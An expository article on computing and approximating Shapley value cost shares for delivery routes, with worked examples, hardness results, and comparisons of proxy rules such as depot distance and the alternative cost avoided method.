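# Proxies for the Shapley Value: Replacing an Intractable Fair Division and Testing the Replacement by Simulation

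## Dividing a shared cost by the Shapley value, and why the calculation becomes impossible

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a cost, or a gain, among the participants who produce it together. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953, and it has become the standard notion of a fair share in cooperative game theory, the branch of game theory that deals with groups able to act jointly. Each participant pays the average amount it adds to the total cost across all the orders in which the participants could have joined. For many real costs, this calculation is infeasible with more than about twenty participants. Practitioners then charge by an easier rule, called a proxy, and researchers test proxies by simulation on cases small enough to compute the true value or estimate it closely.

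Much of this work concerns delivery routes. A truck leaves a depot, visits shops and vending machines, and returns. The company knows what the whole route costs and wants to know what each stop costs. *A Study of Proxies for Shapley Allocations of Transport Costs* (Aziz, Cahan and colleagues, 2016) studies this question for a consumer-goods company in Australia and New Zealand that serves nearly 20,000 locations a week with 600 vehicles. A company like this could bill each stop its share, but more realistically it uses the shares to renegotiate contracts, to decide whether a customer is worth keeping, and to send salespeople into areas where deliveries are expensive and new customers would spread the cost.

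Simple rules can divide a cost unfairly even between two customers. Suppose one customer is 100 km down a road from the depot and a second signs up 5 km further on. The truck's round trip grows from 200 km to 210. If the company charges the newcomer only for the extra 10 km, the old customer still pays for 200, although both need the same road. The Shapley value is the average distance each customer adds across the two possible orders of joining. If the old customer joins first, the two add 200 km and 10 km; if the newcomer joins first, the newcomer adds 210 km and the old customer adds nothing. The old customer is therefore charged for 100 km and the newcomer for 110. This halves the old customer's charge, which gives existing customers a reason to recommend the company to their neighbours.

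### The cost game and the two formulas

A cost game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ participants and a cost function $c$. For every coalition $S$, meaning any subset of the participants, $c(S)$ is the cost of serving only those participants, with $c(\emptyset) = 0$. In the delivery game the participants are the stops, and $c(S)$ is the length of the shortest tour from the depot through the stops in $S$ and back. The depot pays nothing. The literature also calls this the travelling salesman game, after the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding a shortest tour. The truck drives only the tour through all of $N$, but we need the lengths of the other tours to calculate what a stop adds.

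What participant $i$ adds to a coalition $S$ by joining it is its marginal cost, $c(S \cup \{i\}) - c(S)$. The cost of serving $i$ alone, $c(\{i\})$, is its stand-alone cost. Write $P_i(\pi)$ for the set of participants who come before $i$ in an order $\pi$. There are $n! = n \times (n-1) \times \dots \times 1$ orders, and the Shapley value of $i$ is the average

$$SV_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \big( c(P_i(\pi) \cup \{i\}) - c(P_i(\pi)) \big).$$

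Many orders put the same participants ahead of $i$, only differently arranged, and the marginal cost depends on who is already there and not on how they lined up. Grouping those orders together gives the same number as a weighted sum over coalitions:

$$SV_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \big( c(S \cup \{i\}) - c(S) \big).$$

The weight is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Those members can be ordered in $|S|!$ ways, and the participants after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways. The sum over coalitions has far fewer terms than the average over orders, so it is better suited to exact calculation. The average over orders is suited to random sampling.

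### The properties that single it out

The case for the Shapley value rests on four properties that no other rule has in combination.

- Efficiency: the charges add up exactly to $c(N)$. In any single order the marginal costs add up to the total, so their averages do too.
- Symmetry: two participants who add the same amount to every coalition pay the same.
- Dummy: a participant who adds nothing to any coalition pays nothing.
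- Additivity: if the cost is the sum of two parts, a participant's charge is the sum of its charges for the parts.

Only one rule satisfies all the properties, because any cost function can be written as a sum of simple ones, one for each coalition $T$, in which a fixed amount (possibly negative) falls due exactly when all members of $T$ take part. In each simple game, the members of $T$ are interchangeable and everybody else is a dummy, so the first three properties force an equal split among the members of $T$. By additivity, each participant's charge in the full game is the sum of their shares in the simple games. Shapley's original list had only three axioms, according to the entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, because he phrased efficiency so that it also covered participants who contribute nothing.

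Because the Shapley value is additive, a delivery company need not remove parking or loading fees at particular stops before it divides the bill. A fee at one stop raises the cost of every coalition containing that stop by the same amount. It therefore raises the stop's marginal cost by that amount in every order, so the stop's Shapley value rises by exactly the fee and the other stops' charges do not change. An earlier version of *A Study of Proxies for Shapley Allocations of Transport Costs* (Aziz, Cahan and colleagues, 2014) states this as a proposition.

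Additivity is the hardest of the four properties to defend to a customer as fair, because it concerns how the accounts combine and not how anyone is treated. Young (1985), in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, replaced both additivity and the dummy property with monotonicity, which requires that a participant's allocation not fall if the game changes so that their contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same. He proved that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule that satisfies this requirement. He recommended the result particularly for cost allocation, where the underlying game keeps changing. Delivery routes are such a case. If a bridge closes and one shop becomes more awkward to reach in every possible tour, a monotonic rule cannot lower that shop's charge.

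A different approach is to look for allocations that give no group a reason to leave. These allocations form the core, in which no coalition pays more than it would cost to serve that coalition alone. The core can be empty in a delivery game. The Shapley value always exists, but it may lie outside the core even when the core is not empty.

### A route with three stops

Put the depot at one corner of a square of side $a$ and a stop at each of the other three corners. Stops 1 and 3 are next to the depot and stop 2 is diagonally opposite. Aziz and colleagues use this layout as a first illustration, and it is small enough to work through in full. The seven non-empty coalitions cost:

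| Coalition | Shortest tour | Cost | Approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | out and back along a side | $2a$ | $2.000a$ |
| {3} | out and back along a side | $2a$ | $2.000a$ |
| {2} | out and back along the diagonal | $2\sqrt{2}a$ | $2.828a$ |
| {1, 2} | two sides and a diagonal | $(2+\sqrt{2})a$ | $3.414a$ |
| {2, 3} | two sides and a diagonal | $(2+\sqrt{2})a$ | $3.414a$ |
| {1, 3} | two sides and a diagonal | $(2+\sqrt{2})a$ | $3.414a$ |
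| {1, 2, 3} | around the square | $4a$ | $4.000a$ |

Three stops can join in six orders. Each row below adds up to $4a$.

| Order of joining | Stop 1 adds | Stop 2 adds | Stop 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | $2.000a$ | $1.414a$ | $0.586a$ |
| 1, 3, 2 | $2.000a$ | $0.586a$ | $1.414a$ |
| 2, 1, 3 | $0.586a$ | $2.828a$ | $0.586a$ |
| 2, 3, 1 | $0.586a$ | $2.828a$ | $0.586a$ |
| 3, 1, 2 | $1.414a$ | $0.586a$ | $2.000a$ |
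| 3, 2, 1 | $0.586a$ | $1.414a$ | $2.000a$ |
| Average | $1.195a$ | $1.609a$ | $1.195a$ |

The exact values are $(5-\sqrt{2})a/3$ for each near stop and $(2+2\sqrt{2})a/3$ for the far one. Dividing by the total cost gives cost shares of 0.299, 0.402 and 0.299 for stops 1, 2 and 3. The sum over coalitions gives the same answer for stop 2 with four terms instead of six. Stop 2 joins an empty truck with weight 1/3, stop 1 alone or stop 3 alone with weight 1/6 each, and both with weight 1/3.

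The decomposition used in the uniqueness argument explains these shares. Three separate trips would cost $6.828a$. Serving stop 2 together with either near stop saves $1.414a$, and serving the two near stops together saves $0.586a$. These three pairwise savings add up to $3.414a$, but the full route saves only $2.828a$, so the difference of $0.586a$ must be added back. Stop 1 pays $2a$ for its own trip, minus half of each saving it takes part in ($0.707a$ and $0.293a$), plus a third of the correction ($0.195a$), which again gives $1.195a$.

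This allocation also lies in the core. The two near stops together pay $2.391a$, and a near stop and the far one together pay $2.805a$, both well under the $3.414a$ that a tour of either pair would cost. The Shapley value is always in the core when the cost function is concave, meaning that a stop's marginal cost never rises as the coalition it joins gets larger. The cost function is concave in this game, but not in every delivery game.

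### Where the difficulty comes from

With three stops there are seven costs to find. With ten stops there are 1,023, with twenty just over a million, and with thirty about a billion, since $n$ participants form $2^n$ coalitions. Going through the orders would be far worse: twenty stops can join in about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ of them. This growth has nothing to do with trucks. It afflicts any cost game whose cost function has no special structure to exploit, even if each single cost takes a microsecond to look up. (For some cost functions the whole sum collapses into a short formula.)

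The delivery game adds a separate difficulty, because each entry in the list is itself a travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard. No known method solves every case in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. Such a method would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. It would therefore prove that P = NP, contrary to what most researchers expect.

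The two difficulties are best considered separately, because a remedy for one often does not solve the other. Drawing a few thousand orders at random removes the need to visit every coalition, but still requires finding a shortest tour for each coalition that comes up. A fast approximate routing method reduces the computation for each tour, but must still be run for all $2^n$ coalitions.

Aziz and colleagues also wanted the shares for a route within minutes, because their partner company ran more than 600 distinct routes, which could change daily or weekly as customers altered their orders. Planners who use the shares to judge which truck should take which stop need them within seconds or fractions of a second, because they make that comparison repeatedly.

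### Exact values from Bellman's dynamic programme

For small routes, dynamic programming can compute all the coalition costs at once. Bellman (1962), in *Dynamic Programming Treatment of the Travelling Salesman Problem*, found shortest tours by building them from shorter pieces, and estimated that the method could handle up to 17 cities. Michael Held and Richard Karp had the same idea independently.

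The method fills in a table. For every coalition $S$ and every stop $j$ in it, let $p(S,j)$ be the length of the shortest path that starts at the depot, visits everything in $S$ and ends at $j$. With $d_{kj}$ for the distance from $k$ to $j$ and 0 for the depot, the smallest entries are direct trips, $p(\{j\},j) = d_{0j}$. Every larger entry follows from entries one size smaller:

$$p(S,j) = \min_{k \in S,\, k \neq j} \big( p(S \setminus \{j\}, k) + d_{kj} \big).$$

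In words, the best path ending at $j$ must have come from some stop $k$ just before, and the part up to $k$ must itself be the best path of its kind. The saving over trying all sequences is large, because the programme remembers only the best way of reaching each $k$ and forgets the rest. Sending the truck home from its last stop gives the tour:

$$c(S) = \min_{j \in S} \big( p(S,j) + d_{j0} \big).$$

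In the square, the shortest path through stops 1 and 2 has length $2a$ if it ends at stop 2 and $2.414a$ if it ends at stop 1. Adding the trip home, which is a diagonal from stop 2 and a side from stop 1, gives $3.414a$ both times, since these are the same tour driven in opposite directions.

Finding the best route through all the stops requires closing the tour only once, at the end, but the table already runs through every coalition on the way there. Aziz and colleagues observed that closing the tour for each coalition as it comes up gives $c(S)$ for all $S$, and with it every marginal cost in the weighted sum. The exact Shapley value is then a by-product of solving the routing problem. The innermost line of their pseudocode, as printed, mistakenly overwrites a stop's running total with the latest weighted marginal cost instead of adding to it.

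Aziz and colleagues found the procedure very fast up to about 18 stops, after which the table and the number of subsets became unmanageable. When they instead ran Concorde, a leading exact solver for tours, afresh for each coalition, the limit was about 10 stops. The table has $n2^{n-1}$ entries for $n$ stops, which is about 2.4 million for 18 stops, 10 million for 20 and 16 billion for 30. Because each additional stop more than doubles the table, a better computer or more efficient code will raise the limit by only a few stops, and a route of 40 stops will still be too large to compute.

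### Is a guaranteed approximation possible?

Aziz and colleagues state a theorem that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method approximates the Shapley value of a stop in a delivery game within any constant factor $\alpha \geq 1$. A delivery company doesn't need an exact answer, but under the same assumption, no fast method can guarantee even an answer within a factor of two.

The published proof does not work. It starts from a problem known to be hard, deciding whether a graph (a set of nodes with edges between some of them) has a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip along the edges that visits every node once. The proof turns the graph into a delivery game in which two nodes are at distance 1 if the pair is in the transitive closure of the edges, meaning that some path connects them, and at an enormous distance otherwise. In a connected undirected graph, some path connects every pair, so all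 the distances are 1 whether or not the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, and the game's Shapley values cannot be used to tell whether it has one. The 2014 version contains the same step.

Using the edges themselves instead of their closure would fix this problem but break another step of the proof, which requires every stop's Shapley value to be at most 1 when a Hamiltonian cycle exists. In the earlier square with sides of length $a$, suppose the two diagonals are bad roads of length $b$. The four sides form a Hamiltonian cycle, and the full tour still costs $4a$. Repeating the calculation over the same six orders, with $b$ in place of $\sqrt{2}a$, gives $(2a+2b)/3$ for the far stop and $(5a-b)/3$ for each near one. If $a = 1$ and $b$ is very large, the far stop's value is much greater than 1 despite the Hamiltonian cycle, because the stop has to reach the depot along the bad road whenever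 it joins first.

A shorter argument uses efficiency, the property that the Shapley values sum to $c(N)$, the length of the shortest tour. Suppose that no Shapley value is negative and that a fast method returned, for every stop, a figure between its Shapley value and $\alpha$ times that value. The figures would then sum to between $c(N)$ and $\alpha c(N)$, so the method would have found the length of the shortest tour to within a factor of $\alpha$. Sahni and Gonzalez proved in 1976 that no polynomial-time method can do that for arbitrary distances unless P = NP. Aziz and colleagues seem to have had in mind the kind of construction Sahni and Gonzalez used, which sets the distance to 1 along the edges of a graph and to something enormous between all other pairs of stops. The shortest tour is then short exactly when the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, so even a very rough estimate of its length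 would show whether the graph has one.

The condition on signs does not always hold, however. With $b = 8a$ in the square, each near stop has a Shapley value of $-a$ and the far stop pays $6a$. The near stops receive money because they open up a cheap way round the bad roads. When large positive and negative values nearly cancel, each can be right to within a factor of two while their sum is wrong by a much larger factor, and the distances in the Sahni and Gonzalez construction can produce this cancellation. The theorem may well be true, but neither the printed proof nor the efficiency argument establishes it for arbitrary distances.

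Efficiency leads to a hardness result that needs no condition on signs and applies to every allocation rule, fair or unfair. If a rule's charges always add up to within a constant factor of the cost of the shortest tour, then computing the charges is at least as hard as estimating that cost. But a company that has already planned a good route knows its total, and the difficulty of finding $c(N)$ does not show how hard it is to divide that total.

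There is separate evidence on a single participant's share. Levinger, Hazon and Azaria (2019), in *Fair Sharing*, studied passengers who share a taxi from an airport, where nobody pays for a return leg, and proved that no polynomial-time method computes one passenger's exact Shapley value unless P = NP. In their construction one passenger's destination lies at the same large distance $M$ from every other place. Serving this passenger last is always best, so he or she adds exactly $M$ to every coalition except the one containing all the others. The full ride follows a drop-off order that someone fixed beforehand, perhaps a poor one, at a known cost $c(N)$. On joining all the others the passenger therefore adds $c(N) - x$, where $x$ is the length of the shortest path through the other destinations. The Shapley value is

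$$SV = \frac{n-1}{n} M + \frac{1}{n}\big(c(N) - x\big),$$

and anyone who knew it could solve for $x$, which is NP-hard to find. The argument depends on the fixed order. If the full ride also took its shortest path, the passenger would add $M$ there as well, and the value would be $M$ whatever $x$ was.

### Points on a plane

The theorem of Aziz and colleagues concerns arbitrary distances, but the experiments on proxies use synthetic maps of points on a plane. Distances on a plane satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that going from one place to another by way of a third is never shorter than going direct. Dropping a stop from a tour therefore never makes the tour longer, so marginal costs and Shapley values cannot be negative, and the bad roads of the previous example cannot occur.

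Tours are also much easier to approximate under the triangle inequality. A method that Nicos Christofides published in 1976 always finds a tour at most 3/2 times as long as the shortest, and the best general guarantee today is only slightly better. *Maximum Entropy is a 10/7-Approximation Algorithm for the TSP* (Jin, Klein and Williamson, 2026) gives it as $1.5 - 10^{-36}$, from earlier work by Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan, and proves a factor of 10/7 for one special class of instances. For points on a plane, polynomial-time methods can come within any fixed percentage of the shortest tour. So the hardness theorem, even if someone supplies a sound proof, does not rule out a guaranteed approximation on the maps where researchers actually test proxies. Exact Shapley values remain hard to compute there because they add up to the length of the shortest tour, which is NP-hard to find on the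 plane too.

Good approximate tours do not necessarily give good approximate shares, because a marginal cost is the difference between two tour lengths and is often small compared with either. In the square, the last near stop to join adds $0.586a$, the difference between $4a$ and $3.414a$. A routing method that found the shorter tour exactly but overestimated the full one by 5 per cent would put that marginal cost at $0.786a$, about a third too high. On a route of twenty stops, the tours are longer and the typical difference between them is smaller, so the same percentage error in a tour can cause a larger percentage error in the marginal cost. Averaging over many orders may cancel some of this error, but a guarantee about tours does not translate directly into one about shares.

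### Estimators and proxies

Someone who cannot compute the Shapley value exactly can estimate it or replace it. An estimator targets the value itself, and its error shrinks towards zero as the computer does more work. The main example is permutation sampling, which averages a participant's marginal costs over randomly drawn joining orders. Sometimes one can prove how much work is enough. *Approximating the Shapley Value of Minimum Cost Spanning Tree Games* (2026) gives such a guarantee for participants who share the cost of a network that connects them all. Its algorithm samples random orders to estimate each participant's share of the savings from cooperation. The cheapest network for any coalition is easy to find, so the number of joining orders is the only real obstacle, and sampling removes it. In the delivery game, each random order still requires finding a shortest tour every time a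 stop joins.

A proxy is a different rule from the Shapley value. Charging stops in proportion to their distance from the depot, for example, gives fixed shares, and if those differ from the Shapley value, more computing will not bring them closer. Aziz and colleagues chose the word "proxy" over "approximation" because many of the rules they tested stand in for the Shapley value without any provable bound on the error. The scatter among an estimator's samples gives a fair idea of its remaining error, but to find a proxy's error on a given map, one must obtain the Shapley value, or a close estimate of it, some other way and compare. A method that samples joining orders can also be a proxy. If it measures each coalition's cost with an approximate tour, its averages converge to the Shapley value of the approximate costs as the sample grows, not to that of the true costs.

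## Rules of thumb based on distance, stand-alone cost and marginal cost

Over all the joining orders, a participant comes first, second, third and so on equally often, so its Shapley value is the average of $n$ figures, each being the average cost it adds when it joins in a given place. The first figure is its stand-alone cost, and the last is its marginal cost to the full group, $c(N) - c(N \setminus \{i\})$. Both are easy to compute, and the usual rules of thumb base their charges on one or both of them and leave out the places in between. On a route of twenty stops, these two figures carry only a tenth of the weight in the average, so the rules come close to the Shapley value only if the other eighteen figures vary from stop to stop in much the same proportions.

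### Distance from the depot

The simplest rule charges each stop in proportion to its distance from the depot. The cost share of stop $i$ is

$$\frac{d_{0i}}{\sum_{j \in N} d_{0j}},$$

so a stop twice as far away pays twice as much. The company needs only $n$ distances, and the calculation takes no noticeable time. Aziz and colleagues included the rule because they had seen companies use it.

If the road is equally long in both directions, the stand-alone cost of a stop is $2d_{0i}$, so dividing the total by depot distance gives the same shares as dividing it by stand-alone cost. Division by stand-alone cost is popular well beyond delivery routes. Vanovermeire, Vercruysse and Sörensen, in *Analysis of different cost allocation methods in a collaborative transport setting*, note that companies which pool their transport mostly prefer to divide the bill by stand-alone cost or by volume, while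 academics recommend more elaborate methods. Distance rules are also used to divide emissions. Davydenko, Smokers and colleagues (2021), in *GCD as the optimal distance metric for CO2e allocation in freight transport*, compared four ways of measuring distance for this purpose, including the distance actually driven, and recommended the great circle distance, the shortest line over the earth's surface. A customer's figure then doesn't depend on the truck's detours.

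Splitting the cost of a tour in proportion to depot distance charges every stop the same fraction of its stand-alone cost. Under the triangle inequality, a single tour never costs more than separate trips to all the stops, so that fraction is at most one and no stop would pay less with its own truck.

However, the formula does not account for where the other stops are. Gückel and Fontaine (2025), in *Fast Shapley Value Approximation Through Machine Learning With Application in Routing Problems*, give an example with three customers. Two are far from the depot but close together, and the third is much nearer the depot. If the company charges by distance, the two far customers pay most of the bill, and each can object that it adds little cost once the truck is visiting the other. If the company charges by marginal cost instead, the third customer can object that it is much closer to the depot.

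### The saving from dropping a stop

Two rules charge by marginal cost, and they differ in how much replanning they require. For the shortcut distance, number the stops in the order in which the truck visits them, and let 0 and $n+1$ both stand for the depot. If the truck skips stop $i$ and drives straight from the stop before it to the stop after it, the saving is

$$d_{i-1,i} + d_{i,i+1} - d_{i-1,i+1}.$$

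Stop $i$'s share is its saving divided by the sum of all the savings. Once the tour is known, the rule requires three distances per stop. Commercial routing software has used this rule.

The re-routed margin is the saving from removing stop $i$ and finding the best tour of the remaining stops, $c(N) - c(N \setminus \{i\})$, again divided by the sum over all stops. The shortcut tour is one of the possible tours, so re-optimising cannot reduce the saving, and it increases the saving when the removed stop was the reason for visiting the others in their present order. The rule requires $n+1$ shortest tours, one for the full route and one without each stop. Aziz and colleagues name no company that charges this way, but a company needs to know this saving when it considers dropping a customer.

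Aziz and colleagues report that the shortcut distance took about 5, 10 and 15 seconds for routes of 10, 20 and 30 stops, including the time to find the tour. The re-routed margin took about 20, 25 and 30 seconds. Permutation sampling with exact tours took about 75 minutes for 20 stops and more than a day for 30.

The savings usually add up to much less than the cost of the route, so both rules scale them up. This scaling causes two problems. First, a parking fee at one stop counts in full toward that stop's saving and then gets scaled up with the rest, so the company has to take such fees out before applying the rule. The Shapley value does not require this. Second, if every address has two customers, dropping any one customer saves nothing, and the formula divides zero by zero.

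### The alternative cost avoided method

A fourth rule uses both ends of the average. Write $m_i$ for the marginal cost of $i$ to the full group, $c(N) - c(N \setminus \{i\})$. Each participant first pays $m_i$. What remains of the total is then split in proportion to $c(\{i\}) - m_i$, the cost that $i$ avoids by joining the group instead of going alone:

$$x_i = m_i + \frac{c(\{i\}) - m_i}{\sum_{j \in N} \big(c(\{j\}) - m_j\big)} \Big( c(N) - \sum_{j \in N} m_j \Big).$$

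Tijs and Driessen (1986), in *Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems*, give the formula in this form and trace it to the engineers and economists of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the American agency that dammed the Tennessee River in the 1930s. The participants sharing the cost were the purposes a dam serves, such as flood control, shipping and electricity generation. One dam for all three is cheaper than three separate ones. The chapter *Tennessee Valley Authority Program* in the President's Water Resources Policy Commission's *Ten Rivers in America's Future* (1950) recounts that the Act of 1933 directed the agency to work out how much of the cost of its first dams to charge to flood control, navigation, fertiliser, national defence and hydroelectric power. After considering many methods, the agency chose a closely related one that deducts the costs incurred for a single purpose instead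 of the marginal costs deducted in the formula above.

The method's best-known descendant is separable costs-remaining benefits. It replaces a participant's stand-alone cost with its benefit from the project wherever the benefit is smaller, on the grounds that no participant would pay more than the project is worth to it. According to slides from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, federal agencies agreed on it as their preferred method in March 1954. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency for water projects in the western states, describes it in a manual as the most common basis for allocating costs. If every participant's benefit is at least its stand-alone cost, the two methods give the same charges.

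The alternative cost avoided method also has some support that does not depend on its resemblance to the Shapley value. *Characterizations of a game theoretical cost allocation method* (1993) gives two sets of axioms, each of which only this method satisfies. Vanovermeire and colleagues place the method beside the Shapley value on several branches of a decision tree for companies that share trucks. They note that an easier method sometimes behaves much like the one the theory recommends.

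The method needs $2n+1$ coalition costs, which is 41 for twenty participants instead of about a million. In a delivery game the stand-alone costs are simple return trips, so the method takes practically the same work as the re-routed margin. Unlike the re-routed margin, it handles parking fees correctly. A fee at one stop raises that stop's stand-alone cost, its marginal cost and the total by the same amount, so the stop pays the fee and the other stops' charges don't change.

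### The four rules on the square

For the square with the depot at one corner, the rules give these cost shares:

| Rule | Each near stop | Far stop |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.299 | 0.402 |
| Depot distance | 0.293 | 0.414 |
| Shortcut distance | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Re-routed margin | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Alternative cost avoided | 0.303 | 0.394 |

Aziz and colleagues report a largest error of about 11 per cent for depot distance here and a smallest error of about 16 per cent for the shortcut distance. Calculating these errors from the shares gives about 3 and 12 per cent instead.

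The gaps are easier to understand from what each stop adds in each place:

| Place in the order | Near stop adds, on average | Far stop adds, on average |
|---|---|---|
| First | $2.000a$ | $2.828a$ |
| Second | $1.000a$ | $1.414a$ |
| Last | $0.586a$ | $0.586a$ |
| Average (Shapley value) | $1.195a$ | $1.609a$ |

Depot distance uses only the first row, where the far stop adds 41 per cent more than a near one. The second row happens to have the same ratio. In the last row all the stops add the same amount, which brings the Shapley values closer together. Depot distance leaves that row out, so it charges the far stop slightly too much.

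The re-routed margin uses only the last row, so it gives every stop the same value and leaves out both rows in which the far stop is more expensive. The shortcut distance gives the same result because, when any one corner is removed, the best tour of the other two cuts across.

The alternative cost avoided method uses the first and last rows and in effect estimates the second. Its charge is a weighted average of stand-alone and marginal cost, with the same weights for every stop. In the square, the weights are 0.442 on stand-alone cost and 0.558 on marginal cost, so a near stop is charged $1.211a$ and the far stop $1.578a$. Using the same weights amounts to assuming that every stop's added cost falls in the same way from first place to last, but a near stop's falls sooner. A near stop adds only $0.586a$, its minimum, once the far stop is on the route, whereas the far stop adds that little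 only when both near stops are there. The method therefore charges the far stop slightly less than its Shapley value.

### When the alternative cost avoided method is exact

With two participants there are no places in between, and the method equals the Shapley value. The marginal cost of participant 1 is $m_1 = c(N) - c(\{2\})$, so the cost it avoids is

$$c(\{1\}) - m_1 = c(\{1\}) + c(\{2\}) - c(N).$$

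The expression is the same for participant 2, which means that the two split the remainder equally. The remainder, $c(N) - m_1 - m_2$, is also $c(\{1\}) + c(\{2\}) - c(N)$. Each participant therefore pays

$$x_i = m_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(c(\{i\}) - m_i\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(c(\{i\}) + m_i\big),$$

the average of what it adds when it joins first and when it joins last. For the customers 100 km and 105 km down the same road this gives 100 and 110 km, as before. (If cooperation saves nothing, the formula has a zero in the denominator, but each participant then simply pays its stand-alone cost.)

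The method's agreement with the Shapley value extends to any number of participants if savings arise only between pairs, so that a coalition's cost is the sum of its members' stand-alone costs minus a fixed amount for each pair. A participant who joins last receives the savings from all its pairs. Averaged over all orders, it receives half of them, because each partner joins before it in half the orders. Each participant's Shapley value is therefore midway between its stand-alone and marginal costs, which is also the value the method gives. In the square, the pairwise savings overstate the true saving by $0.586a$, and this three-way correction causes all of the method's error.

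Larger groups give it more room to go wrong. Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, compared separable costs-remaining benefits with the Shapley value on two water supply problems, in both of which they took the benefits to be large enough for it to coincide with the alternative cost avoided method. For three hypothetical towns sharing a cost of \$10.6 million, the charges were 6.02, 3.56 and 1.02 million against Shapley values of 6.03, 3.53 and 1.03. Six groups of municipalities in southern Sweden were a harder test. The figures are in millions of kronor:

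| Group | Stand-alone cost | Marginal cost to all | Alternative cost avoided | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21.95 | 17.36 | 19.54 | 20.01 |
| H | 17.08 | 9.85 | 13.28 | 10.71 |
| K | 10.91 | 0.82 | 5.62 | 6.61 |
| L | 15.88 | 6.40 | 10.90 | 10.37 |
| M | 20.81 | 12.89 | 16.66 | 16.94 |
| T | 21.98 | 14.06 | 17.82 | 19.18 |

Group H pays 24 per cent more than its Shapley value, and group K pays 15 per cent less. H owns a lake pipeline with spare capacity, which makes it a valuable partner for its neighbours. The coalition costs listed by Young and colleagues show that H adds an average of 17.08 million when it joins first, and 13.61, 10.33, 7.26, 6.12 and 9.85 million when it joins second through sixth. When it joins just K and L, it adds only 0.47 million. Tijs and Driessen later noted the general weakness that the method ignores coalitions with more than one member but fewer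 than $n-1$. H saves its partners the most in those coalitions.

The Swedish case exposes a second fault. If the joint project overruns by 4 million kronor and the costs of the alternatives stay the same, K's charge falls by 160,000 kronor. The overrun raises every group's marginal cost by 4 million, so the remainder to be split shrinks from 22.44 million to 2.44 million, and K had been paying the largest part of that remainder. Under the Shapley value, each of the six groups would pay a sixth of the overrun. Young and colleagues concluded that the method may be one of the worst as a standard of fairness. For someone who only wants to approximate the Shapley value, the 24 per cent error matters more than this fault.

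### Layouts on which the rules fail

Aziz and colleagues built small maps on which depot distance and the shortcut distance approximate the Shapley value very poorly. The maps do show that these proxies can fail, but several of the printed ratios contain mistakes.

In the first layout, $n-1$ stops share one address at distance $a$ from the depot, and the last stop lies alone at distance $a$ in the opposite direction. The route costs $4a$. The lone stop adds $2a$ whenever it joins, so its Shapley share is 1/2, and the others divide the other half. By depot distance all the stops pay $1/n$. The lone stop's depot share divided by its Shapley share is therefore

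$$\frac{1/n}{1/2} = \frac{2}{n},$$

where the paper has $1/(2n)$. Either expression goes to zero as stops are added. Each of the other stops pays $2(n-1)/n$ times its Shapley share, which approaches double. The shortcut distance errs in the opposite direction. Skipping one of the stops at the shared address saves nothing, so the lone stop pays for the entire route, $4a$, when a truck of its own would cost $2a$.

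The next layout moves the lone stop out to distance $(n+1)a$. The route now costs $2(n+2)a$, of which the lone stop is responsible for $2(n+1)a$. Its Shapley share is

$$\frac{2(n+1)a}{2(n+2)a} = \frac{n+1}{n+2},$$

which is close to 1 on a long route, although the paper simplifies the fraction to 1/2. Its depot share is $(n+1)/(2n)$, so it should pay $2n/(n+2)$ times what depot distance charges, or nearly twice as much. Each stop at the shared address has a Shapley share of $1/((n-1)(n+2))$ and a depot share of $1/(2n)$. With twenty stops that is 0.24 per cent against 2.5 per cent, an overcharge by a factor of more than ten on a very small bill. The shortcut distance does well for the lone stop here, charging it 1 instead of $(n+1)/(n+2)$, but still charges the others nothing.

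The shortcut distance fails with only two stops if one is on the way to the other. If the stops are at distances $a$ and $2a$ from the depot along one road, skipping the nearer one saves nothing, so the shortcut distance assigns it no cost, although its Shapley share is 1/4. Depot distance gives it 1/3. With more stops along the road, the shortcut distance assigns the whole cost to the last one.

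The Shapley value has a short formula when all stops lie along one road from the depot. Tijs and Driessen describe the equivalent rule for airport runways, where all planes share equally the cost of the length that the smallest needs, the larger planes share equally the cost of the next stretch, and so on. For stops at distances $a$, $2a$ and $3a$ from the depot, the Shapley shares of the total cost are 0.111, 0.278 and 0.611. Dividing the cost in proportion to depot distance gives 0.167, 0.333 and 0.500, and the alternative cost avoided method gives 0.133, 0.267 and 0.600.

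The remaining layout has two stops beside the depot and two stops next to each other far away. Skipping any one stop saves the same tiny distance, so each pays a quarter of the bill under the shortcut distance. Under the Shapley value, the two distant stops pay almost half each and the two near stops pay almost nothing.

Aziz and colleagues did not consider the alternative cost avoided method, but it gives the exact Shapley value on all four of these layouts (on the last, only if the way from the near pair to the far pair passes the depot). Wherever a stop adds the same amount to every coalition, its stand-alone and marginal costs are equal, and the method charges that amount. But the method fails on the first layout if the lone stop gets one neighbour at its own address. No stop then has any marginal cost, so the method splits the bill in proportion to distance from the depot. The two neighbours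 should each pay a quarter of the bill, but with twenty stops on the route the method charges each of them a twentieth.

The table gives the cost shares with twenty stops in the layouts that have a shared address:

| Layout and stop | Shapley value | Depot distance | Shortcut or re-routed | Alternative cost avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 stops at $a$, one opposite at $a$: lone stop | 0.500 | 0.050 | 1 | 0.500 |
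| The same: each other stop | 0.026 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.026 |
| 19 stops at $a$, one opposite at $21a$: lone stop | 0.955 | 0.525 | 1 | 0.955 |
| The same: each other stop | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 18 stops at $a$, two opposite at $a$: each of the two | 0.250 | 0.050 | undefined | 0.050 |
| The same: each other stop | 0.028 | 0.050 | undefined | 0.050 |
| Two stops on one road, at $a$ and $2a$: nearer stop | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.250 |
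| The same: farther stop | 0.750 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.750 |

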